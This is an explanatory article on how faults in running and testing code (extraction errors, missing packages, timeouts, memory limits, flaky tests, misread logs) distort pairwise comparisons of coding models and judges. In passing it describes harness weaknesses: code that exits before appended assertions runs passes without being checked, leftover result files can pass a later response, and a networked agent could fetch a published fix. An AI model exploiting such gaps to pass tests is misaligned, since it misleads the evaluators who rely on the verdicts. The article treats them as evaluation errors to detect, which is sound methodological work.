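# Execution noise in pairwise coding evaluations: how errors in running and testing code distort comparisons of models and judges

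## What is a pairwise coding evaluation, and how does running the code decide it?

A pairwise coding evaluation compares two pieces of code that AI models wrote for the same task to determine which is better. Researchers use these comparisons to rank models and to measure how well a *judge*, a language model or person, picks the better of two responses. "Better" usually means that one response does what the task requires and the other does not, though it could also mean more readable or faster.

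Code is easier to evaluate than an essay because it can be run against tests, which in the simplest case are inputs with known correct outputs. A program called the *harness* extracts the code from each response, runs it against the tests and records a pass or fail, which is that response's *verdict*. The harness runs the code inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory and network access.

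Some researchers score responses by hand instead of using a harness. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored 450 responses this way and measured how closely judge models' scores followed theirs. They note that execution requires comprehensive tests and a configured environment, and that it doesn't measure readability. But hand scoring is slow, and most large comparisons of coding models rely on a harness's verdicts.

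### From response to verdict

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model receives a problem statement with a few sample inputs and outputs, and must write a program that also passes a set of hidden tests, about 17 per problem on average in the 2024 release. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection from Python to twelve languages and describes its grading in enough detail to follow a response through it.

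The harness first has to find the code, because models often wrap their programs in explanation. Ivanova and colleagues ask the model to put its program inside a marked code block, and their harness takes whatever the block contains. Models do not always comply, so some harnesses have fallback rules, which are guesses about the intended program. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes a harness for short Python exercises that looks for words such as "import" or "def" if it finds no code block, and treats them as the start of the program. If the opening line of the required function is missing, the harness adds it.

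Next the code needs somewhere to run. Ivanova and colleagues give each language its own container, a sealed-off software environment with the right compiler or interpreter. Their sandbox allows six seconds per test and 4 GB of memory, with no network access. In the sandbox that *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes, the operating system caps processor time, memory and file size, and ends any program that exceeds a cap. Such limits are useful because a program may loop forever or interfere with the machine, but the evaluator has to choose their values. The public code for LiveCodeBench leaves both the time limit and the number of parallel checking processes as settings.

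The harness then tests the program. For example, if the task is to count the ways to choose 2 things from 5, the harness starts the program, feeds it "5 2", and compares the output with the expected "10". Other harnesses call a function directly and check assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error when a stated condition is false. The tests come from various sources. AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, but LeetCode does not, so for LeetCode problems Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate test inputs.

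Finally the harness turns what happened into a verdict. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) sets out the usual contest procedure, which has five labels for failure:

- *compile error*: the program did not compile;
- *time limit exceeded* or *memory limit exceeded*: the program went over its budget;
- *runtime error*: the program ended abnormally;
- *wrong answer*: the program finished, but its output did not match.

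A program passes only if it produces correct output on every test within the limits. Otherwise, the harness reports the first failure. Some evaluators leave this stage to a contest site. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) describes a script that submitted each extracted program to LeetCode and collected the site's labels.

A pairwise comparison generally reduces all five labels to "fail". Only "wrong answer" comes from comparing the program's output with the expected output. The other four mean that the program stopped before its output could be compared. A program that printed 11 instead of 10 therefore gets the same verdict as one that the sandbox stopped just after the six-second mark.

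Tasks drawn from real software projects are evaluated in the same way, but with a more complex set-up. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of such tasks, the model receives a codebase and a description of a problem reported on GitHub, and it responds with a patch, a set of edits to the code. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists five steps: prepare the environment, apply the patch, run the project's tests, grade, and report. *UTBoost* (2025) explains that some tests check that the patch fixes the reported problem, and the rest check that it has not broken anything that worked before. A patch has to pass both kinds. The harness can also run the *reference solution*, the known correct answer supplied with the task (SWE-bench calls it the gold patch), so the evaluator can check the set-up on code that should pass.

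The SWE-bench harness records more detail about failures than most harnesses do. Its *Evaluation Guide* distinguishes "unresolved" tasks, where the tests ran and did not pass, from "errors", where the harness could not produce a result, perhaps because the patch did not apply or the container did not start. Two further counts flag failures that probably came from the environment and failures that could have come from either the environment or the patch. The ordinary totals still include these flagged cases, so a response that failed because a browser never started counts as a failure.

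### Comparing two models

The most direct pairwise design gives two models the same tasks and lines up their verdicts. Here is an invented example with 500 tasks:

| | Model B passes | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A passes** | 360 | 30 |
| **Model A fails** | 20 | 90 |

Model A passes 390 of 500 tasks and Model B passes 380, a gap of two percentage points. The two verdicts match on 450 of the tasks, so the gap comes entirely from the other 50. Two responses to the same task form a *discordant pair* when the harness passes one and fails the other.

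The McNemar test, the standard statistical test for such data, uses only the discordant pairs, as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) explains. If the two models were equally likely to win each discordant pair, the number of wins for Model A would follow a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. With 50 discordant pairs, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would then occur about 20% of the time, so this table does not justify concluding that Model A is better.

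Both models are tested on the same tasks to reduce the part of their scores that depends on which questions the evaluator picked. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that models with similar overall accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so comparing them question by question can remove much of this luck and reveal much smaller differences between them.

Published rankings can depend on very few discordant pairs, so a few changed verdicts can reorder entries that are close. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the existing verdicts on 254 SWE-bench submissions task by task. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened for sound tests and clear descriptions, the two leading entries each resolve 396. Among the top thirty, no entry differs significantly from the one ranked next to it on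 the McNemar test.

### Scoring a judge

The other common design tests the judge instead of the models that wrote the code. Running code requires tests and machines, so developers want a language model that can read two responses and pick the correct one. To measure how well a judge does this, an evaluator needs pairs whose correct response is already known, which the harness supplies by running the code.

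In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one of the larger datasets of this kind. They started from 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems published between May 2023 and April 2025 and had several models write multiple responses to each. They ran every response against LiveCodeBench's tests and labeled it "good" if it passed all of them and "bad" if it failed any. For each model, they then drew one good and one bad response to each problem at random, dropping problems where the model's responses were all good or all bad. This yielded between 200 pairs (Claude-4-Opus) and 430 pairs (Gemini-2.5-Flash) per model.

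That procedure gave 2,103 pairs. In another 2,409, which concern code repair, the judge sees a faulty program, its error message and two attempted fixes. The harness labelled these fixes in the same way. In the last 840, which concern tests, the judge sees two test cases, each an input with a predicted output, and has to say which prediction is right. Jiang and colleagues labelled these by comparing the predictions with outputs already in the dataset, without running any new code. So 4,512 of the 5,352 pairs take their labels from running model-written code in the harness.

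The judge reads the problem and both responses and must choose one. It judges each pair twice, once with the good response first and once with it second, and the score is the average over both orders. Both orders are needed because, for some judges, order alone changed the result by as much as 14%. Jiang's judges do not see the code run, but some other judges do receive test results, including timeouts and crashes, as in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026).

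The judge's *agreement* is the share of pairs on which its choice matches the harness's verdicts. The best judge in the study, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 82% on the code-generation pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Jiang and colleagues call this figure accuracy, as most papers do, but it measures accuracy only if the verdicts are right. Every harness-labelled pair in the dataset is discordant, because a pair was included only if the harness passed one response and failed the other.

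*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset, works on the same principle. It covers general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics as well as code, and only 42 of its 350 pairs are for coding problems, again from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o wrote all the responses, so that a judge could not pick the winner by recognising a better model's style. Tan and colleagues noticed that their automatic checkers had rejected some correct answers because of formatting, so they had GPT-4o-mini grade the responses too and removed those on which it disagreed with the checker.

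JudgeBench's scoring is also stricter than CodeJudgeBench's. A judge that chooses one response in the first order and the other after the swap gets no credit for that pair. A judge that always picks the response shown first would therefore score zero on JudgeBench but 50% on CodeJudgeBench, so scores from the two datasets are not directly comparable.

### Four sources of error

Both designs treat the harness's verdict on a response as true, but the verdict can be wrong in two ways. A response is correct if it does what the task asks on every permitted input. A *false fail* is a correct response that the harness records as failing, and a *false pass* is an incorrect response that it records as passing. The false-fail rate, *f*, is the share of all correct responses that are recorded as failing, not the share of recorded failures that are correct. The false-pass rate, *g*, is the share of all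 incorrect responses that are recorded as passing.

*Execution noise* means wrong verdicts caused by how the code and its tests are run, rather than by the code itself or the choice of tests. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found both false fails and false passes while repeating an earlier study of code review. The original study's software counted process startup time toward the program's time limit, so many correct programs failed their own tests when Farrag's computer was busy. The false passes came from a script for a set of basic Python exercises. The script defined its assertions but never called them, so a wrong program could pass without having its answers checked.

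Badly chosen tests also produce wrong verdicts, even when the machine runs every program correctly. A test suite can be too weak to catch a faulty program. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses 1,046 programs from an online contest site that had passed all the site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. A suite can also be too strict. Suppose a task asks for any two numbers in the list 3, 7, 4, 6 that add up to 10, and the test expects "3 7". A program that prints "4 6" is correct but fails. Jain and colleagues left problems with several correct answers out of LiveCodeBench because input-output tests cannot grade them properly.

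A wrong verdict is due to execution noise if running the same code against the same tests on a machine and harness with no faults would give the right one. If the verdict would still be wrong, the error comes from bad tests. Separating the two takes work in practice, because a raw count of false fails or false passes includes both.

Variation in what a model writes is separate from execution noise, because the code itself changes. A language model given the same problem twice will often write two different programs, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls this variation prediction noise. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues took five responses per problem from each of three models. Gemini-2.5-Flash had both passes and failures on 430 problems, and on 267 of them four responses passed and one failed. An evaluator who sampled only one response to such a problem could have recorded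 either a pass or a fail, and either verdict could have been correct for the program sampled.

Lastly, judge error is when the judge chooses the worse response. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) caused such errors by changing the judge's instructions while keeping the candidates and their labels the same. When the prompt included distracting material, a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between two unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5%.

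When a judge disagrees with the test results, an agreement score doesn't show which of them is wrong. For example, if the test harness fails a correct program because the machine was busy, and the judge reads that program and rightly prefers it, the evaluation marks the judge wrong.

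## How do timeouts, environments and harness bugs produce wrong verdicts?

To record a pass, the harness has to find the right code, run it in a working environment, let it finish and read its output correctly. A fault at any of these stages can fail a correct program. Faults seldom make an incorrect program pass, because it would still have to produce the expected output on every test, so most execution noise is false fails. False passes come mainly from errors in checking the output.

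An *unstable error* is a wrong verdict that may change when the harness runs the same code again, such as one caused by another job slowing the machine. A *stable error* is a wrong verdict that recurs on every run in the same set-up, such as one caused by a missing package. Rerunning the code can reveal unstable errors but not stable ones.

| Stage | Fault | Usual error | On a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
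| Extraction | Harness takes the wrong block or garbles the code | False fail | Stable |
| Environment | Package missing, or different language version | False fail | Stable |
| Environment | Dependency has to come over the network | False fail | Unstable with a live connection, stable without one |
| Environment | Files or data remain from an earlier run | Either | Depends on what ran before |
| Time | Other jobs slow the program | False fail | Unstable |
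| Time | Start-up uses up much of the limit | False fail | Stable, unless the total is close to the limit |
| Memory | Brief spike crosses the limit | False fail | Often unstable |
| Reading the result | Harness misreads the test log | Either | Usually stable |
| Reading the result | Harness takes a clean exit for a pass | False pass | Stable |

### Extracting the code

A response may contain several blocks of code, such as a slow first attempt, the final program and an example of how to use it. If the harness tests only the first or last block, it runs the slow attempt or the usage example instead of the final program, and a correct response fails. Rerunning the test gives the same result because the harness picks the same block each time.

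How much the extraction rule matters depends on how the models write. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared two rules on one model's responses. The harness got syntactically valid code from 33.10% of responses when it took the last block, and from 33.12% when any block could count. Nearly all the remaining failures came from an extra closing bracket in the code itself. Without extraction, the figure fell to 0.04%. The comparison checked only syntax, so it could not detect when a rule picked a valid block that wasn't the answer.

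The harness can also damage code while extracting it. Some prompts ask for the program inside JSON, and models sometimes encode the line breaks twice, so the harness gets one long line with stray backslashes instead of line breaks. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that pass rates fall almost to zero unless the harness corrects this. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes a harness that removes reasoning text from the start of a response and accepts a code block left unclosed because the response ended too soon.

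These faults can affect one model more than another. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (Rabbi, Saha and Yang, 2026) studied programs that models had translated between programming languages. Even when the prompt asked for code alone, Magicoder mixed prose into about 5% of its programs, compared with less than 1% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder. Compilers treat prose as a syntax error, so a harness that doesn't strip it out will fail more of Magicoder's correct programs.

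Rabbi and colleagues also found programs that defined the right function but never called it. These programs ran without error but failed because they printed nothing. They are closer to true failures, because the task was to write a program that prints an answer, although a harness could check for the missing call and add it.

Function names cause a similar problem. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, without naming it, and the tests call `count_vowels`. A model that names its function `vowel_count` fails every test. Strictly speaking, this is a bad test rather than execution noise, but it looks the same to the evaluator as an extraction error because in both cases the harness could not find the function.

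### Setting up the environment

The sandbox needs whatever software the program relies on. C programs that use mathematical functions, for example, often build only if the command includes the flag `-lm`, which links in the maths library. Rabbi and colleagues found that evaluation scripts tend to use a minimal command without such flags, so correct programs fail before they start. They blamed the set-up for a failure only if the unchanged program passed after they changed the set-up.

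Missing packages can also produce wrong verdicts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a JudgeBench pair whose losing response failed only because it used a Python package that the sandbox lacked, while the winning response would have been too slow for LeetCode itself. An outdated language version can also make a program fail. For example, `math.lcm`, which finds the least common multiple, was added in Python 3.9, so a program that calls it crashes on earlier versions.

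Security restrictions can also stop a correct program. The sandbox in *Klear-CodeTest* allows only listed system calls (requests that a program makes to the operating system) and makes the usual folder for temporary files read-only, so a correct program that tries to save a file there would fail. *Klear-CodeTest* compared this sandbox with Firejail, a widely used alternative, by running Python solutions to 8,234 contest problems in both. In its own sandbox 7,058 passed, compared with 6,851 in Firejail. The problems and tests were the same, so the net difference of 207 must come from the sandboxes or from variation between runs.

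Software projects often depend on packages that the harness downloads when it runs the tests, and a failed download causes an error that may not recur in the next run. Many evaluators cut the internet connection, partly because online packages change and partly because a coding agent, a model that works through a task with tools, could download the published fix. They then have to store the packages in advance. If they store only those that the reference solution uses, which is the obvious choice, a correct patch that needs a different version fails every time.

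*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows that missing packages can make a passing patch fail. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks in the style of SWE-bench, and rebuilt a store of packages from the reference solutions. They then ran 15 patches that had passed the official evaluation. Six failed all three runs, but passed all three once the researchers added the packages they needed. The reference solutions passed without those additions, so the usual check of the set-up would have missed the problem.

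Ding and colleagues picked these tasks because the reference solution changed a package, so six in 15 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. In a broader sample, they just switched off the network, and none of the 59 patches this could have affected failed. If the patches are independent, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

Data left over from an earlier run is the only environmental fault that readily causes both false failures and false passes. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that runs all of a program's tests in turn within a single process, so stored values can carry over between tests. A correct program that keeps a running total might start the second test with the total from the first, and fail. Leftover files can cause a false pass. If one response writes the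 expected results file and the harness doesn't delete it, the next response may pass without writing anything. These errors recur on every run if the harness always runs the same responses and tests in the same order, and occur intermittently if it doesn't.

### Running out of time

A time limit can apply to processor time, which counts only the time a processor spends running the program, or to wall-clock time, which counts all the time from start to finish. The two are nearly equal when a program has a processor to itself, but they diverge when jobs share a machine.

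A correct program that needs 6 seconds of processor time can fail a 10-second wall-clock limit if the machine is busy. On an idle machine, it finishes in about 6 seconds and passes. If another job takes half the processor, the program needs 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 seconds, so the harness stops it at 10 seconds and records a failure. The same happens whenever the program gets less than 60% of the processor. A limit of 10 seconds of processor time would have let it finish.

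Wall-clock limits are nonetheless common. The harness in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026), for example, stops each program after 30 seconds. One reason to use such a limit is that a program waiting for input that never arrives uses almost no processor time, so a processor-time limit alone might never stop it. But under a wall-clock limit, checking more programs in parallel to save time may cause false fails.

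Start-up time makes this worse, as in the software that Farrag found was marking correct programs as failures on a busy computer. If a language takes half a second to start and each test has a one-second limit, the program has only half a second to do its work.

Most programs finish well before the time limit. Chambon and colleagues timed about 298,000 test runs on LiveCodeBench problems and found that the share still running hardly changed between 2 and 10 seconds. A program that needs a tenth of a second would have to run a hundred times slower to miss a 10-second limit, so moderate load is mainly a risk for programs that already use much of the time limit.

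However, a response has to pass every test, so even rare faults add up. If each test has a probability *q* of failing for reasons unrelated to the code, and these failures are independent, a correct program with *n* tests fails with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

When *q* is 0.1%, that comes to 3.0% for 30 tests and 9.5% for 100. Chambon and colleagues use this formula for breakdowns in their execution service, and note that assuming independent failures is a simplification. When failures come in bursts, the same number of failed tests affects fewer programs.

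### A local sandbox compared with a dedicated service

Chambon and colleagues also compared two ways of running the same code. They were training models to write faster programs, so they needed reliable timings as well as verdicts. Their original sandbox ran on the same machines as the models. The alternative, a dedicated service on separate machines, gave each job its own processor cores and allowed 1 GB of memory and 10 seconds per test.

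On a sample of 50 problems with large inputs, 2.59% of runs failed in the local sandbox, compared with 0.38% on the service. Usable timings were available for 93.3% of program-and-test combinations locally and 99.2% on the service, and for some problems up to half the timings were missing. Some runs exhausted the machine's memory, and others ran slightly over the time limit.

The timings that did come back were unstable. The researchers reran unchanged programs in the local sandbox, 425 times across 23 problems, and ranked each program's speed against a fixed set of human solutions. On average, the best and worst rankings for a problem were 41 percentage points apart, so the same program could look faster than most human solutions on one run and slower than most on the next. The researchers tried to correct the local timings with four formulas for converting them into the service's timings,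 but all four did worse than guessing the average.

When the time limit was generous, the choice of set-up affected pass rates much less than speed rankings. With a 10-second limit, the local sandbox and the dedicated service gave similar results because nearly every correct program finished well within the limit. With a 0.1-second limit, one model's pass rate was 17.9% in the local sandbox and 0.84% on the service. The service failed more programs because it generally reported longer times.

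To measure the effect of load, the researchers ran the same 724 timing jobs in the local sandbox while adding other work to the machine:

| Added load, as a share of the machine's processor capacity | Jobs that did not complete |
|---|---|
| None | 294 (41%) |
| 50% | 485 (67%) |
| 100% | 531 (73%) |
| 200% | 613 (85%) |

These percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary pass-or-fail testing, because 41% of the jobs failed even without added load. The increase is still informative, since the jobs did not change.

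The dedicated service normally resolved 98% to 99% of responses without help, but that share fell to 54% in the worst burst of faults. At that low point, the service was returning replies that the harness could not interpret while reporting no outright infrastructure errors, so an alarm that counted only reported errors would have missed the problem.

### Running out of memory

A container usually has two memory settings: the amount the system reserves for it and a hard limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains that setting both to the same value, as happened in Anthropic's runs of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, can leave too little room for brief spikes in memory use. Suppose a program normally uses 1 GB but briefly needs 4.1 GB while it copies a large table. With a hard limit of 4 GB, the system kills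 it, although it would otherwise have finished correctly. If the peak varies between runs, for instance because several processes sometimes peak together, the error may occur in some runs but not others.

The tests themselves can also use up the memory. Ding and colleagues allowed 8 GiB per container, but the test processes exceeded that limit on four tasks from one JavaScript project. The researchers couldn't finish checking the set-up for those tasks or judge the models' patches.

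How the sandbox counts memory can also affect the verdict. Rabbi and colleagues found C programs that declared enormous arrays, sometimes over 16 GB, because the original program had done something similar. *Klear-CodeTest* limits virtual memory, which includes space that a program has reserved but not used. Under such a limit, a program with an oversized array fails every time, even if it uses only a small part of the array. A limit on memory in use might let it pass.

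When programs under test share memory with the rest of an experiment, one failure can affect much more than a single verdict. Chambon and colleagues ran large tests in the local sandbox during seven training runs. All seven runs crashed repeatedly and never finished, because the tests used up memory on machines that also held the model.

### Reading the result

When a program finishes, it returns an exit code to the operating system, and zero conventionally means that nothing went wrong. Some harnesses treat zero as a pass. If such a harness adds its assertions to the end of the model's code, and that code ends with a command to exit, the program stops before it reaches the assertions. The exit code is still zero, so the harness records a pass without checking anything. The script that Farrag found, which never called its assertions, had the same effect. These errors are stable, so a wrong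 program passes on every run.

Other harnesses use a program called a parser to find test results in a log, where the tests print one line per result. If the model's code prints a message in the middle of such a line, the parser may miss the result, and a harness that treats missing results as failures will then fail a correct patch. A harness that looks only for reported failures can instead pass an incorrect patch if the log breaks off before a failure is printed.

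Software that prepares the tests can also introduce errors. Rabbi and colleagues used a language model to convert Python tests into Java. About 5% to 10% of the conversions were wrong, sometimes because they contained an invented expected value, so correct Java programs failed. Stating the required data types in the prompt reduced the error rate to under 1%.

A harness can correctly fail a program but record the wrong reason. A grader in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) had no label for crashes and recorded them as wrong answers. When its developers reran 300 programs labelled "wrong answer", 170 were crashes, 128 were real wrong answers and two were borderline slow. All 300 would still count as failures in a pairwise comparison. But a crash can indicate a missing package or too little memory, and an evaluator who sees only "wrong answer" has no reason to check for either.

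### Is slow code wrong code?

A timeout shows only that a program had not finished. With more time, it might have printed the right answer, printed a wrong one or run forever. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) took programs that had exceeded their time limits on LiveCodeBench and reran them with limits 100 times as long. The programs came from versions of one model under 18 conditions, which differed in the model's training and in whether it could use tools. Each condition had between 69 and 167 programs.

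| Outcome with 100 times the time limit | Share of programs, lowest to highest condition |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 16–40% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 1–11% |
| Ran out of memory | 5–14% |
| Still ran out of time | 42–68% |
| Other | 1–8% |

The programs that ran out of memory had originally looked only slow because they reached the time limit first. They were a minority, but more time alone would not have let them pass. For programs that still had no clear outcome, the researchers asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet whether the underlying logic was correct. Combining both steps, they concluded that 5% to 32% of the original failures concealed a bug, though that range depends partly on a model's judgment of code that never finished.

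Whether a slow program with sound logic should fail depends on the task. Contest problems state the maximum input size, and their time limits are meant to rule out programs that are too slow for it. Given a list of 100,000 numbers, a program that compares every pair makes about 5 billion comparisons. If the task requires a faster method, a timeout is a true failure, and Zheng and colleagues kept counting such programs as failures even when they passed with extra time. But if a prompt asks for a function that sorts a list and doesn't mention speed, the limit is only a guard against endless loops. A program that would have returned the right answer after 40 seconds is correct, and stopping it at 30 produces a false fail.

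When speed is part of the task, the time limit defines which programs are correct, so the harness can return different verdicts under different limits without making a mistake. Suppose two responses take 4 and 8 seconds to run. With a 10-second limit, both pass. With a 6-second limit, only the faster one passes, which makes them a discordant pair. With a 3-second limit, both fail.

A time limit is also set with a particular language and input size in mind. Rabbi and colleagues found benchmarks that kept the original program's time limit after translation, so a Python version of a fast C++ program could fail even with the right algorithm. They recommend adjusting the limit for each language. Chambon and colleagues saw similar failures caused by input size. For one problem, they ran a new set of generated tests on 17 human solutions they had already verified as correct. Only two passed, mainly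 because the inputs were so large that the others timed out. They attributed these failures to faulty tests.

A timeout is execution noise if the program would have met the limit on the intended machine with nothing else running. Suppose the limit is 10 seconds. If a program needs 6 seconds on an idle machine but times out because it has only half a processor, its timeout is a false fail. A program that needs 12 seconds on an idle machine fails correctly, but the harness stops both at 10 seconds and records the same label. Rerunning them on an idle machine would distinguish them if the limit stayed at 10 seconds, but both would pass with 100 times the limit.

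## How often does the same code get a different verdict?

The simplest way to measure unstable errors is to rerun the tests on the same code and count the verdicts that change. Ding and colleagues did this on a large scale in a second study. Verdicts almost never changed between runs on one machine, but they changed more often when the machine, the installed software or the list of required tests differed.

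The code came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own software and uses test verdicts to choose which versions to build on. Its developers published 6,006 evaluations, each a verdict on one version's patch for one SWE-bench Verified task. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 of them, covering 15 versions of the agent and 200 tasks from three Python projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy).

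Each patch ran three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor to imitate a busy machine. Every run started in a fresh container with 8 GiB of memory and no network access. None of the 11,574 runs ran out of time or memory.

### Reruns on one machine

Only two evaluations gave mixed verdicts across the three runs with four processors, and both were for the same Sphinx task. They were also the only two whose majority verdict changed when the runs had a quarter of a processor. Patches for the same task face the same tests, so their verdicts are often unstable together. Counted by task, one in 200 was unstable, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 2.35%. Treating the evaluations as independent would give an upper limit of about 0.33% of evaluations.

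The slow runs had so little effect because none reached a time limit. Chambon and colleagues saw far more failures under load, but they were timing programs on large inputs. Three slow runs per patch are also too few to detect a small increase in the failure rate. To detect such increases, *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023) used 300 runs on each of 16 combinations of processor, memory, disk and network settings.

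A further 23 evaluations (1.19%) gave the same verdict in all six runs, but it was the opposite of the archived one:

| Evaluations | Tasks | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | One Astropy task | SWE-bench had dropped a test from the required list |
| 9 | Two Sphinx tasks | Required tests fetch a web address, and the reruns had no network |
| 7 | One Django task | Unknown |

The Astropy verdicts changed because the standard for passing changed, so those changes are not execution noise. A decision about the sandbox changed the Sphinx verdicts. Ding and colleagues could not explain the Django verdicts, and results from a second machine made them more puzzling.

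### Changing the machine and the software

One of the researchers repeated all 11,574 runs on another machine, and 99.49% of the verdicts matched those of the corresponding runs on the first. Of the 59 that differed, 42 came from the seven Django evaluations in the table. Those patches had passed all 42 runs on the first machine but failed all 42 on the second, with database errors like those in the archived logs, so their verdicts on the second machine matched the archived ones.

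An evaluator with only the first machine would have seen 42 passes and had no reason to doubt them, while one with only the second would have been just as confident that the patches failed. From one machine's results, an evaluator can't tell a consistent error from a reliable verdict.

Changing the software had a similar effect. SWE-bench distributes each task's environment as an image, a stored copy of the files from which a container starts. The first reruns used old versions of the 200 images, all of which SWE-bench had since rebuilt. Ding and colleagues ran every patch three times in the new images on the second machine. The majority verdict changed for 16 evaluations (0.83%). Eight of these were Astropy patches that failed every run in the old images and passed every run in the new ones. The two sets of images contain different versions of pytest, the program that runs the tests, and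 the old logs record errors in the test suite. The researchers did not swap pytest alone, so they can't say that it was the cause. The other eight changes involved unstable or timing-sensitive tests.

A newer version of the SWE-bench harness at first accepted none of the 6,006 archived logs because it requires markers around the test output that the older version did not write. After the researchers added the markers, every verdict matched.

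Stable errors can be much more common in a harness an evaluator has built from scratch. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes one that ran the reference solutions for 50 SWE-bench tasks and failed 23 of them every time. For seven tasks, the test names pytest generated did not match those SWE-bench had recorded. Rerunning the tests would have produced the same 23 failures, but one run was enough to reveal the errors because the evaluator already knew the code was correct.

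Ding and colleagues didn't know which of the agent's patches were correct, so they can't say which of two conflicting verdicts was right. For the nine Sphinx evaluations, the rerun is more likely to be wrong, since it cut off a connection that the tests need. For the Django evaluations, there is little evidence either way. The 1.19% is not an error rate, because it includes some cases where the archive may have been right and leaves out any correct patch that failed both in the archive and in every rerun.

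A scan of the logs shows roughly how many errors of that last kind there could be. In 189 of the 1,929 evaluations (9.8%), all three runs in the old images showed signs that the test suite had not finished properly, such as an error message after the last test result. In the rebuilt images, 13 of the 189 no longer showed those signs, and eight of the 13 then passed. Most of the rest may be harmless, because the scan also flagged some suites that had finished.

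The changed verdicts did not alter the archive's main results. The best version of the agent had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87. For each of them, the 23 disagreements added as many passes as they removed. The three systems in the archive, the full agent and two restricted variants, also stayed in the same order. But the margins were wide, and Ding and colleagues knew them before they started. A lead of two or three tasks would have been a harder test, especially because all 23 disagreements came from four tasks.

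### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. Research on flaky tests is much older than the evaluation of coding models and uses many more reruns. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2% to 4% of tests were flaky in the datasets that researchers had labelled by running the tests repeatedly. The figure is probably too high for software in general, because researchers tend to choose projects already known to have flaky tests. It also counts every test that ever changed its result, including tests that failed once in thousands of runs.

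The earlier formula for a correct program with many tests also works for one test that runs many times. If the runs are independent, it gives these chances of seeing at least one failure:

| True failure rate | 3 runs | 10 runs | 500 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 39% | over 99.9% |
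| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 5% | 63% |

Three runs, the number that Ding and colleagues used, would therefore miss the instability in 97% of evaluations where a correct patch fails 1% of the time. Their result rules out frequent instability on those tasks but provides little evidence about rare failures. Even after 10,000 runs for each of 23 releases of one package, which took about 70 years of processor time, *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) warns that rare flaky tests may have gone undetected.

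Rerunning tests also can't reveal flakiness if its cause is absent from the machine. Gültekin and colleagues ran their own tests 500 times on one configuration, and note that they would have missed any test that fails only on another operating system, with different language settings or under load. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) describes tests that are flaky in some projects and stable in others. A test's failure rate in a given environment is therefore more useful than a single label of flaky or stable.

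Some flaky tests depend on the clock. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java test that writes a file header in two ways and checks that the results are identical. The header includes the time to the nearest second, so the test passes if both writes happen within the same second and fails otherwise. With a two-second pause inserted between the writes, it failed every time. A busy machine can cause such a pause, so load can produce a false fail even when the program is nowhere near its time limit.

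The network is a more common cause. Gültekin and colleagues collected 86 tests of web applications that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. One test, which waits up to 90 seconds for live price data, had failed 44 times and passed three times. The researchers could explain 36 of the 86 from the test code and logs, and they attributed 23 of those to the network or an outside service. They couldn't explain the other 50 without guessing, so an evaluator who finds an unstable verdict may not be able to identify the cause.

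The lack of network access may partly explain why Ding and colleagues saw so little instability, since test results could not vary with the state of the connection. However, tests that needed the connection failed every time, as in the nine Sphinx evaluations.

Flaky tests also tend to fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects. Of the 810 flaky tests, 606 (75%) belonged to groups that tended to fail in the same runs. The groups averaged 13.5 tests each. In one project, two login tests failed in the same eight runs out of 10,000, each time because the computer refused a connection. Network problems contributed to the failures in 25 of the 45 groups, and faulty outside software or services contributed in 14.

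False fails are therefore likely to come in bursts. A harness with a false-fail rate of 1% that checks 500 correct responses will wrongly fail five on average. If the errors are independent, most evaluations will have between one and nine. If they all come from a network fault that affects one evaluation in ten, nine in ten evaluations will have none and the rest will have about 50 each. Two clean evaluations in a row would then be weak evidence that the third will be clean.

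### Tasks that stop working

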